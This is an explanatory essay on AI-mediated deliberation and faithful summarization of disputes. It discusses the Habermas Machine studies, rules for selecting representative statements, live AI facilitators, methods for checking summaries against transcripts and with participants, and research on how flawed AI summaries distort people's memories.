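With these invented scores, the first candidate ranks highest by average score, but Asha rejects it. The second ranks highest by lowest score. Hardly anyone could reject it, but it leaves out the bays. Neither formula rewards a statement for mentioning her objection. In the experiments, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to people's agreement.

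Group members preferred their favourite machine-written candidate to their favourite opinion from another member 65 percent of the time. On questions that had divided a group, the model produced a candidate that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41 percent of cases.

One published example shows how a group statement can misrepresent people in the group. Three people answered whether the UK should lower speed limits. The first wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The second said yes, citing pollution, fuel and deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." This contradicted the first two people, who both wanted some limits lowered. The statement then recommended stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of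 driving too fast. It included the second person's reasons, but as topics for education rather than arguments for a lower limit. Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from statements on divisive questions, not to illustrate a failure.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on what the members had written, by silently withholding one or two opinions from the model. People whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement about 0.47 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than people whose opinions the model used. They take this as evidence that the model tailors its statements to the group, which seems right. But half a point is a small drop for people whose opinions were left out entirely, so a mediator who relied on agreement ratings to detect such omissions would often miss them. They also warn that someone could present a consensus as unanimous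 and so misrepresent the minority.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, grew out of this system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of public debate inspired it. They call it a caucus mediator, meaning that it deals with each person privately and the members never talk to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

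1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election.
5. The members see the leading candidates, rate them and rank them for real. The same voting rule picks a winner.
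6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The language model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The system repeats the simulated election and the members vote again.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Using rankings instead of scores removes one incentive to exaggerate. Under the 2022 formula, Ben could have gained influence by sounding ten times as keen as everyone else, whereas in a ranking his first choice counts the same however strongly he feels. The voting rule also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. One rule of this kind, the Schulze method, picks any candidate that beats each of the others one against one. Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings for the street meeting:

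| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Build it only if the bays stay | Safe street for everyone | Build it as planned |
| Ben | Build it as planned | Safe street for everyone | Build it only if the bays stay |
| Carla | Safe street for everyone | Build it only if the bays stay | Build it as planned |
| Dev | Safe street for everyone | Build it as planned | Build it only if the bays stay |

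"Safe street for everyone" wins because it beats each of the other statements by three votes to one. Only Asha ranks her preferred statement above it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers each person's votes on the candidate statements at this stage instead of asking for them, and that people then rank only the top four. If the reward model predicted Asha's votes from Ben's view of her as an opponent of the lane, it could eliminate the one statement she would have chosen, and she would never know it had existed.

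### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments included 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. This comparison had no critique stage. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed more with its statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

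Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, also judged the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by briefly trained amateurs. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view, the two questions that come closest to measuring faithful representation.

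In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people, members preferred the statement revised using critiques to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether people just preferred whichever statement came last, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 245 people in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that was not given the critiques. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

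### How much weight the minority gets

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used numerical representations of meaning to place every opinion and every group statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then looked for the weight w that best fits

statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion

On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinion is at 10 on a scale and the minority's is at 0, the first statement is at 7.1 and the revised one is at 6.4. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

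This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority, and it compares well with ordinary AI summaries, which tend to represent minorities less well than everyone else. But the measure shows which way a text leans, not what it mentions. "Safe street for everyone" and a statement that set out Asha's objection in full would probably both sit near the middle of the line. The line is also a rough measure, since positions on it explained only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

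The result is also an average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that nothing in the design guarantees a minority any influence in a particular case, and proposes a voting rule that would. With this rule, a minority group could at least block the statements it disagrees with most. That would have protected Asha from "Build it as planned", but not from a vague statement she only mildly dislikes.

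### What happened to people's own views

People rated their positions before and after the sessions. The researchers scored each group's agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge.

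People said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not moved in 60 percent. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement, rather than their original opinion, best expressed what they now thought. The statement may have put their view better than they had. Some people may also have adopted a fluent text without noticing what it left out, as Stevens argued can happen with a straw man of one's own position. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Someone who wants to know what Asha thinks should keep her original words as well as her vote for the final statement.

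The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with a disagreement compared with 20 to 26 percent. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved towards the majority because they had read more statements leaning that way, and found no such link.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. They found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit, which were probably the most entrenched, didn't change. Views in a long-running local dispute, such as a street's ten-year argument about parking, may be similarly hard to shift.

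### The case against aiming for agreement

The machine's critics mostly accept these results but dispute what they mean. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design rules out a discussion that ends with the parties recognizing that they can't agree, because the election always produces a winner and therefore a group statement. The machine's name is also awkward, because Habermas calls consensus unattainable in recent work. On this reading, people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement, but the discussion doesn't fail if they never reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who thinks that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

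Other critics worry that AI mediation removes useful friction. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra writes that people come to understand one another's values through disagreements and emotional reactions, and that a machine that spares them the encounter may produce only an illusion of consensus. Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. Enríquez and colleagues support using AI in public debate but share some of this worry. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, they argue that AI should make information easier to access without removing the slow work of understanding other people and reconsidering one's own view.

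A third complaint is that the process leaves people too little to do. Each participant writes twice and rates twice. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens". People supply preferences, and a calculation finds the wording they will tolerate. Asha never gets to ask Ben why he thinks she wants to kill the lane.

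*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the published results fit two explanations for the high ratings, though it doesn't call the findings wrong. Participants may have engaged with opposing views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have found a framing acceptable enough to everyone. The control experiment can't distinguish between these explanations either, because its participants read one another's opinions but could not reply. None of these studies compared the machine with five people talking to each other.

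This last criticism is the most serious one for faithful representation. If a tactful phrase can earn the same ratings as a real settlement, readers can't tell from the ratings whether Asha's objection was answered. Whether or not democracy should aim at consensus, a neighbourhood that needs a decision by Thursday may reasonably want some agreement.

### The authors' later answer

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) responds to some of these criticisms. It defines "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set an agenda for the next discussion. People might also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they still disagree with it.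 The paper describes the machine's texts as proposals for people to criticize, not binding decisions.

They concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. But nobody has to perform for their neighbours, and people can state unpopular views anonymously. In surveys after the 2024 sessions, people mostly felt that they had affected the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

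This partly answers the first objection. A statement in the form "agrees on X, disagrees on Y" would have kept the disabled bays on the record, and a developer could ask for that form by changing the prompt. But the 2024 system learned from people's ratings and rankings, and a statement that announces a disagreement may well rank below one that plays it down. The reply to the third objection is weaker still. *The Deliberative Deficit* treats acceptance of a fair process as a result of people reasoning together, and the machine leaves out that step.

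Tessler, Evans and colleagues also note that their 2024 system did nothing to make the candidate statements diverse beyond rejecting exact duplicates, so people may have voted on a list that contained nothing close to their view. They add that the reward model's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest showing participants the predictions about them so that participants can correct mistakes. A mediator could go further and ask each person to confirm a summary of their view before it drafts anything.

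For large groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. Residents could inspect the text at every level, an advantage over a single summary of a thousand comments. But an objection like Elena's would have to survive three rounds of drafting. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, it would reach the final text about half the time.

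### Selecting people's own statements

A mediator can avoid rewording people's views by choosing from the statements they wrote. On Polis, an online platform for public consultations, for example, participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis with the Habermas Machine because Polis shows how people disagree without reducing the disagreement to a single text.

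Selecting from participants' own statements preserves their wording but can still misrepresent them. If Asha votes with the lane's opponents on every statement about parking, the software may put her in their group, and a careless report would then describe her group as opposing the lane. A popular statement can also be false, and "Asha wants to kill the lane" might get more votes than anything Asha wrote.

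If a short report includes only the statements with the most votes, one majority's favourites can fill it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares this method with rules from voting theory that guarantee a place to every large enough group. The basic guarantee, called justified representation, covers any group of at least n/k people who all approve some statement in common, where n is the number of voters and k is the number of statements the report can hold. At least one person in each such group must approve a statement in the report.

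Suppose the ten residents of the second meeting approve only statements from their own camp, which for Elena means statements about ambulances.

| Statements in the report | Smallest group with a guarantee | School run (6) | Trade (3) | Elena (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| 3 | 4 | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| 4 | 3 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
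| 10 | 1 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

If the report has four places and fills them by a simple count of votes, all four could go to statements about the school run. Justified representation requires the list to include one about trade. Elena is guaranteed representation only if the report has as many places as there are residents, which would make it too long to be a summary.

The rule also guarantees only that at least one member of a group will approve a selected statement. If one of the three residents who care about trade approves a selected statement about the school run, the rule is satisfied, though the other two may support none of the statements. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every resident to a selected statement so that each statement represents about the same number of people. With four statements, each would represent two or three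 residents. Elena would be assigned to one even if she approved none of them.

Hafid and colleagues tested several rules for picking statements on American discussions about the right to protest. On the two most divisive questions, with 105 and 307 participants, more than a fifth of people approved none of five statements picked at random. Picking the statements with the most approvals did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. The rules with guarantees did much better when the list was very short, and the researchers' own version, which also avoids near-duplicates, usually did best with two or three statements. No rule was best on every measure. Favoring statements approved across political groups was a reasonable compromise, but it requires information about everyone's politics.

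Participants in that data voted on only a few statements each, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. The researchers counted a person as approving a statement if the model's estimate passed 50 percent. Their findings held up on a second set of data with complete votes, from a British citizens' assembly, so the predictions probably didn't distort the comparison between rules. But a report that said "Carla approves of this statement" based on a predicted vote would credit her with a view she never stated.

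### AI facilitators in live discussions

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which keeps people apart, an AI facilitator joins them while they talk. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with 879 people and $7,200 in real donations. Groups of three discussed by text how to divide money among three charities, and each person proposed a split before and after the five-minute discussion. Every group did this three times with different charities. Groups whose final proposals were closer together had more influence on where the money went, so they had a reason to agree.

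The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared having no facilitator with having a facilitator that summarized the discussion or one that asked questions when it noticed problems, such as agreement without reasons.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either study, but there was little room for it to do so because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. It did change some decisions. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators often restated a split that one person had proposed, and that the repetition made an unusual proposal look like a starting point for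 everyone. They had not planned this analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A facilitator that recaps "Ben feels that Asha wants to kill the lane" attributes the claim correctly but also repeats it, which should worry anyone who mediates a quarrel.

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". But they did not take more equal turns, and each group sent 14 messages per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The phrase may be a little harsh, since a person can be better understood without sending more messages. Still, participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that the facilitator gave anyone more of a voice. In the first study, people liked the two wordiest models best, which each wrote about five times as many words as the three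 humans combined.

People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer going without a facilitator, which suggests that there would be demand for one in a real dispute, but it is less clear whether it would help. The charity groups were strangers with animal names such as Lion and Goose. They mostly agreed from the start, and none of them stood to lose something like a disabled parking bay. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* covers a situation closer to a real quarrel, but its dispute was simulated.

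## Checking a summary against the transcript and with the participants

Participants in the charity experiment liked having a facilitator even though it did not make their turns more equal, so people's approval is a weak sign that a text represents them well. A stricter test is to verify that a person's own words support each view the summary credits to them, and that none of their denials contradict it.

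### The procedure at the street meeting

The summary to check is "Asha and the shopkeepers oppose the lane; Carla leans against." The checker, a person or a program, first lists each speaker's exact words, then makes a second list of only the denials.

| Speaker | Statements | What the speaker denied |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | "I am not against the bike lane"; "I am against losing the disabled bays outside the clinic" | Being against the lane |
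| Ben | "So Asha wants to kill the lane" | Nothing |
| Carla | "I neither support it [the lane] nor oppose it until I see a traffic count" | Supporting the lane; opposing it |
| Dev | "People say shopkeepers only care about parking" (repeating others); "I never said that"; "I back the lane if we get loading hours" | Having made the remark about shopkeepers |

Next, the checker splits the summary into units, each with one speaker, one stance and one claim, and compares each unit only with that speaker's turns.

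| Unit | Support | Conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha is against the lane | None | "I am not against the bike lane" | Fails |
| The shopkeepers are against the lane | None, since no such group spoke | Nothing to compare | Fails |
| Carla leans against the lane | None | "I neither support it nor oppose it" | Fails |

The first unit fails because nothing Carla said supports it, even if leaning against a plan falls short of opposing it and her sentence doesn't strictly contradict the summary. The second unit also fails, even if "the shopkeepers" means Dev, because he backs the lane on a condition.

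The result for Asha depends on the rule that the checker uses only her own turns. If it searched the whole transcript, it would count Ben's sentence as support. Other people's turns can help interpret a remark, for instance by showing that Carla's "it" means the lane, but they are not evidence of what the speaker thinks.

The last step is to rewrite each failed unit from the list of statements, or to attribute the accusation to the person who made it. "Ben said that Asha wants to kill the lane" passes because it is a claim about Ben, and his own words support it. The corrected summary could read, "Asha said she is not against the lane but objects to losing the disabled bays outside the clinic. Ben said she wants to kill it, and did not give his own view. Carla wants to see a traffic count before she supports or opposes it. Dev backs it if it comes with loading hours."

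These tests cover only what the summary contains, so at the end the checker also has to go back through the list of speakers and look for anyone left out of the summary.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, though mostly for other purposes.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| List statements with exact quotes | Partly tested. Notes on each speech, including quotes, reduced the effect of speaking order in parliamentary summaries |
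| List denials separately | Proposed only. The nearest test is a prompt for medical notes that asked for important negations and changed other things too |
| Break the summary into units | Researchers do this to score summaries, but usually with facts rather than stances |
| Compare each unit with the speaker's own turns | Partly tested. Researchers have compared reconstructed views with each member's own speech, but not to catch a denied view |
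| Rewrite, or credit the charge to its author | Proposed only |
| Ask the speaker | Tested for wrong names, with simulated users |

The accuracy of the first list depends on the names in the transcript. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) studied this at Otter.ai, which makes meeting notetakers. They generated 570 hours of artificial meetings so that they knew who had said and promised what. From the audio alone, a set of OpenAI models assigned about 49 percent of tasks to the right person. With voice samples, a list of members and the organization's documents, the figure rose to 69 percent. In one case, the system wrote Devon Ashby's name as "Bevan" until it had the extra material. Giving the summarizer a list of participants beforehand may prevent more errors than proofreading afterwards.

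### Entailment checks

A program can compare each unit with the speaker's turns by testing for textual entailment. It takes a passage and a claim, and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For a view v credited to speaker s, the rule could be to accept v only if

max P(t supports v) ≥ 0.9 and max P(t contradicts v) < 0.1

where t ranges over the turns of s. Suppose the view is "Asha opposes the lane". Her sentence about the bays might get a probability of support of 0.2, and her denial a probability of contradiction of 0.97, so the program rejects the view on both counts. If Ben's turn were in the pool, support might rise to 0.95. The contradiction would still block the view, which is one reason to run both tests.

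A high threshold for support rejects fair paraphrases along with bad ones, and someone has to review each rejection, but a low threshold lets through bad paraphrases such as "Dev backs the lane".

*DIAL-SUMMER* provides the closest recent accuracy figures for dialogue. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely beat chance at spotting changed meanings when they judged whole summaries of calm, two-person conversations. Checking one short claim against a few of one person's sentences is narrower and may well be easier, but the program doing it can make the same mistakes as a summarizer in a dispute. It might treat the remark Dev was only repeating as his own view, or take sarcasm literally. If Asha retracts a claim, her earlier turn still supports it, so the program also has to track which turn came last.

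### Anchoring each line to a quote

Quote anchoring requires every line of a summary to include an exact quotation from the person it describes, ideally with a timestamp. A program then searches that person's turns for the quotation. The search needs no language model or judgement about meaning, so it gives the same result every time. It would have caught Perplexity's altered version of the union leader's "savage pay cuts". It would also have caught ChatGPT's attribution of Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky, if it searched only Zelensky's words.

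A genuine quotation can still mislead. Asha's turn contains the words "not against the bike lane". A summarizer could cite only the last four words to support "Asha opposes the lane", and a search would find them in the transcript. Requiring whole sentences prevents this, but the summarizer could still cite her full sentence about the bays for the same claim and pass the search. A reader or an entailment check therefore has to decide whether the quotation supports the summary line. An exact match also doesn't help if the software transcribed her words incorrectly, so the time stamp should lead to the recording.

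Direct tests of anchoring in disputes are lacking, but research on AI agents is somewhat encouraging. *Your saved summary is an index, not evidence*, an article on how AI systems store information, describes a 2026 system called EMBER, by Li, Banerjee and Che. It keeps verbatim excerpts instead of summaries, and it beat the strongest comparable system with limited storage. The article also gives a counterexample from medicine. Eight doctors worked on eight cases each, and those with a summary alongside the patient's chart did no worse than those with the chart alone. The doctors with summaries could still consult the whole chart and did, which suggests that a summary does little harm when the reader can look things up. A councillor with two-line minutes can't look things up unless the quotations are attached.

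### Why a second model is weak evidence

A developer could skip these checks and ask another language model whether the summary is faithful. This takes little effort and can work well for narrow questions, such as whether a model has repeated an earlier answer, but the question of whether a summary is fair to Asha is much less clearly defined.

The main problem with using one model to check another's summary is that both can make the same mistake. Suppose a meeting summary has 100 lines, ten of them wrong. A checker that catches 80 percent of errors, whatever their cause, leaves two. But if six of the ten arose because the summarizer read "against" near a person's name as a sign that the person was opposed, and the checker reads it the same way, the checker misses all six. It catches about three of the other four, which leaves nearly seven errors. Running it five times would not help much,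 because it would tend to repeat the same misreading.

Porada and colleagues saw something similar when they made their artificial transcripts more realistic. One model revised each transcript, and another judged whether it was real. In early trials, a judge from the same model family as the reviser mistook the revised transcripts for real ones after a single round, although they still had obvious signs of being artificial. The researchers then switched to a judge from a different company.

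Their results also show that a judge's score can reveal little. When a set of Gemini models received the extra material, they assigned 63 percent of tasks to the right person, up from 7 percent. On an earlier subset of the meetings, every exact measure improved, but the LLM judge rated the summaries slightly less faithful than before. For the OpenAI models, the judge's rating rose only modestly, from 3.10 to 3.40 out of 5, even though many more names were right. The mismatch is partly because the judge read the summaries and not the task lists. Still, a council that saw only the judge's ratings would not know that one version of the minutes had most of the names wrong.

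Agreement between models has the same weakness. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, used separate copies of a model to label its data and settle disagreements. It describes the outcome as "model-instance agreement rather than human validation", and people reviewed a sample separately. Dividing the work this way also makes sense for summaries. Models can flag suspicious lines, and people can check those lines and a random sample of the rest to find what the models miss.

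### Asking the speaker

Asha can explain what she meant, which a person or program can't always tell from the transcript. In a 1951 talk on communication, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed a rule that each person in an argument must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings accurately, to that speaker's satisfaction, before making their own point. He suggested trying this in the middle of a quarrel, though he expected people to find it hard when feelings ran high. He thought a neutral third party could help by understanding each side and clarifying its views.

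Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, built on Rogers's idea in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. He proposed that debaters first state the opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction, then say under what conditions it would be right. Before arguing his own side, Ben might tell Asha, "You want the lane to leave the clinic's bays alone, and if patients really have no other way in, you have a point."

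Qualitative researchers use a related practice called member checking, in which they show interviewees the transcript or the researcher's interpretation and ask whether it is right. In their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba called it the most important technique for making findings credible.

An AI mediator can restate everyone's views, but then the participants don't have to understand one another. Under Rogers's rule, Ben has to restate Asha's view in a way she accepts, so he has to understand it. If software writes the restatement and Asha approves it, the record is accurate, but Ben may still believe that she wants to kill the lane. To get both an accurate record and Ben's understanding, the mediator could ask him to restate her view before it drafts anything.

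Some experiments already use a version of the rule. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, uses a model to condense each participant's belief into one sentence that the participant "would concur with". Participants then rate how strongly they believe the sentence. That suits an experiment on belief, but a mediator would need a different question, because a low rating could mean either that the summary is wrong or that it is right and the person only half believes it. The model is also instructed to frame the belief as an assertion and leave out the evidence for it. Carla's suspended judgement would be difficult to fit into that format, and Asha's reason would be left out.

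A mediator should therefore ask two separate questions, "Is this what you said?" and "Is it still what you think?" This avoids much of the trouble that arises when people revise their position in hindsight. Suppose Asha learns the next day that the council will build a new car park behind the clinic, and tells the mediator that she never minded losing the bays. The mediator can check the transcript for what she said at the meeting and rely on her for what she thinks now. The minutes can read, "At the meeting Asha objected to losing the disabled bays. The next day she said she no longer minds." If the second sentence replaced the first, Ben's reply at the meeting would seem to attack an objection Asha never made.

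People may also reject an accurate summary because it is unflattering. If Ben had said that anyone who objects to the lane is happy to see cyclists die, he might well reject a summary that included the remark. If "to that speaker's satisfaction" gives him a veto, the people who behaved worst could delete the most. It seems fairer to let speakers correct how a summary describes their view but not remove their exact words. Ben could still ask to include the sentence before or after the quotation, if it changes the meaning, or add that he went too far.

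The opposite error, giving Asha a better argument than she made, is harder to catch because she has good reason to approve it. Some people will also approve whatever they receive because they are tired of the dispute or don't want to seem difficult. Comparing the approved text with Asha's quotations catches the improved argument and some of the errors she might approve for these other reasons.

Some participants can't be reached. A resident may leave early, give no address or ignore three emails. The summary should then stay close to that person's words and mark the entry as unconfirmed, since a lack of reply doesn't show that the entry is accurate. In a consultation with 2,000 comments, nearly every entry would be unconfirmed. The organizers could ask a random sample of writers to check how the report describes their comments, which would at least estimate how often it misrepresents people.

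### Correcting names during the meeting

Asking participants to check a summary right away leaves less time for hindsight to affect their answers. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people correct one kind of error, remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, during the meeting.

1. Each person records a few seconds of speech and their name.
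2. Software transcribes the meeting as it happens and matches each segment to the most similar voice.
3. After every ten segments, GPT-4o shows a short summary of who contributed what.
4. Anyone who spots an error says a wake word and the correction, such as "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."
5. GPT-4o finds the words in question and moves them to the right person. If the corrected stretch is long enough, the system also keeps it as a new sample of that person's voice.

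A segment sometimes includes several speakers, so the system also tries to split it wherever the voice changes. He and his colleagues tested the system on 16 recorded meetings of three or four people, about nine hours in total.

| Version | Speech under the wrong name |
|---|---|
| No splitting or corrections | 22.05% |
| Splitting mixed segments | 17.33% |
| Splitting, and moving corrected words | 17.67% |
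| Splitting, and keeping corrected speech as voice samples | 12.55% |
| The full system | 10.43% |

Moving the corrected words did not help on its own. There were only about a dozen corrections per meeting, each covering a few seconds, and some were wrong. About 70 percent of the benefit beyond splitting came from the voice samples alone, which helped the software recognize people for the rest of the meeting, and the rest came from combining the samples with the moved words. One extra sample of each voice from early in the meeting brought the error down to 12.96 percent without any interruptions. Somebody had to mark those samples precisely by hand, but in a heated meeting that may be better than having people stop to address the software.

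GPT-4o played the participants in this experiment and made the corrections with access to the true transcript, whereas real people would be working from memory while trying to follow an argument. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 78.9 percent of the corrections were accurate. The only human trial had three participants, all co-authors of the paper. They made 13 corrections in 51 minutes, each typically taking 18.5 seconds, and the prototype recognized nine of them. It often failed to recognize non-English names, which could make it hard to correct a record about Asha.

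The simulated participants did slightly better with the summary than with the transcript, and it was shorter, at 38 words for ten segments compared with 153. But He and colleagues note that a mistaken summary can prompt people to "correct" a transcript that was right. The system handles only corrections about who spoke, so it can't process "I said that, but it isn't what I meant". If Ben and Asha disagree about which of them said something, it acts on whichever correction it receives.

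### What happens when people check from memory

Most participants who receive a summary will compare it with what they remember. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how reliable memory is. People watched a short animation of a red car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that was either accurate or named the wrong sign, and then took a two-choice memory test.

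SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports results for the 328 people who passed the attention checks. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants generally remembered the video, since 96.6 percent knew whether it took place by day or at night.

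*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did how much they trusted AI. Distrust may not help much in other settings either. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown with user reviews, participants were mostly sceptical of the summaries, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. So a line at the top of the minutes saying "AI-generated, may contain errors" is unlikely to protect readers' memories.

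The experiment is a limited guide to disputes. The researchers put the wrong sign into the summaries themselves, so the result shows the effect of such an error, not how often AI makes one. A road sign is also an incidental detail, whereas Asha cares about the bays and would probably notice if the minutes said she didn't. By contrast, in a 2025 study covered by PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading summary of an article raised false memories only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Talking to a misleading chatbot raised them the most, which is more worrying for mediators than for summarizers.

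People may be worst at remembering who contributed what. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) had participants work on ideas with or without an AI and later try to say where each idea had come from. It estimates that even when they recognized an idea, they remembered its source only about two times in five. Asha may be sure that she objected to losing the bays but unsure whether "no other step-free entrance" was her phrase, Carla's or the summarizer's.

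The result matters most when participants vouch for one another's statements. When Ben, Carla and Dev check what Asha said, they are in much the same position as the viewers of the video. If all three read "Asha asked the council to drop the plan" and then agree that she did, their agreement doesn't count as three independent confirmations, because the same sentence may have shaped all three memories.

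Two safeguards against false details in AI-generated reports have some support. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they strongly identified with the police. Actively looking for errors or watching the body-camera footage largely reduced the harm. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the benefit more cautiously as "partial protection". For the street meeting, the recording or transcript would take the place of the footage, and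 asking Asha "What is wrong with this?" rather than "Is this all right?" would prompt her to look for errors.

The wording and timing of the request matter too. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which people watched a robbery and then answered misleading questions, including one about where the robbers had parked their car. About a third later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, though there was no car, and the false memory was still there a week later. A mediator that asks Asha, "When you opposed the lane, were you thinking of the clinic?" could create a false memory in the same way. SmarterArticles recounts a 1978 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, in which misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before a memory test than when they received it right after the event.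 Showing people a draft and immediately asking whether it matches their memory is therefore close to the worst arrangement.

A safer order would be to ask each person for their position in their own words soon after the meeting, then show them their quotations, and only then show them the draft. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for structuring recall in this way. People in the study watched a short robbery video and wrote down what they remembered with help from GPT. Those who felt they understood the event better trusted GPT's output more, and a guided procedure brought people's sense of clarity closer to what they could actually recall. Nobody has tested the full sequence on people in a dispute. It also takes more effort than clicking "approve", so a mediator might save it for the lines that the transcript check flags and for anything that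 one participant says about another.

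## Training and testing models for even-handed description

A summary can pass every check against the transcript and still treat people unequally. Suppose Ben had also argued at the street meeting that the lane would prevent crashes, and Asha had argued that patients need the disabled bays. A summarizer could write, "Ben explained that the lane would prevent crashes. Asha claimed that patients need the bays." The transcript supports both sentences, but "explained" suggests that Ben is right, while "claimed" suggests that Asha may not be.

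A summarizer is even-handed if it applies the same standard of charity, detail and scepticism to every side. It applies charity unevenly if it tidies up Asha's clumsy sentences but quotes Ben's worst one word for word, and detail unevenly if it keeps Dev's condition but shortens Carla's request for a traffic count to "undecided". A quick check is to imagine the same remark coming from the other side and ask whether the summarizer would have handled it differently.

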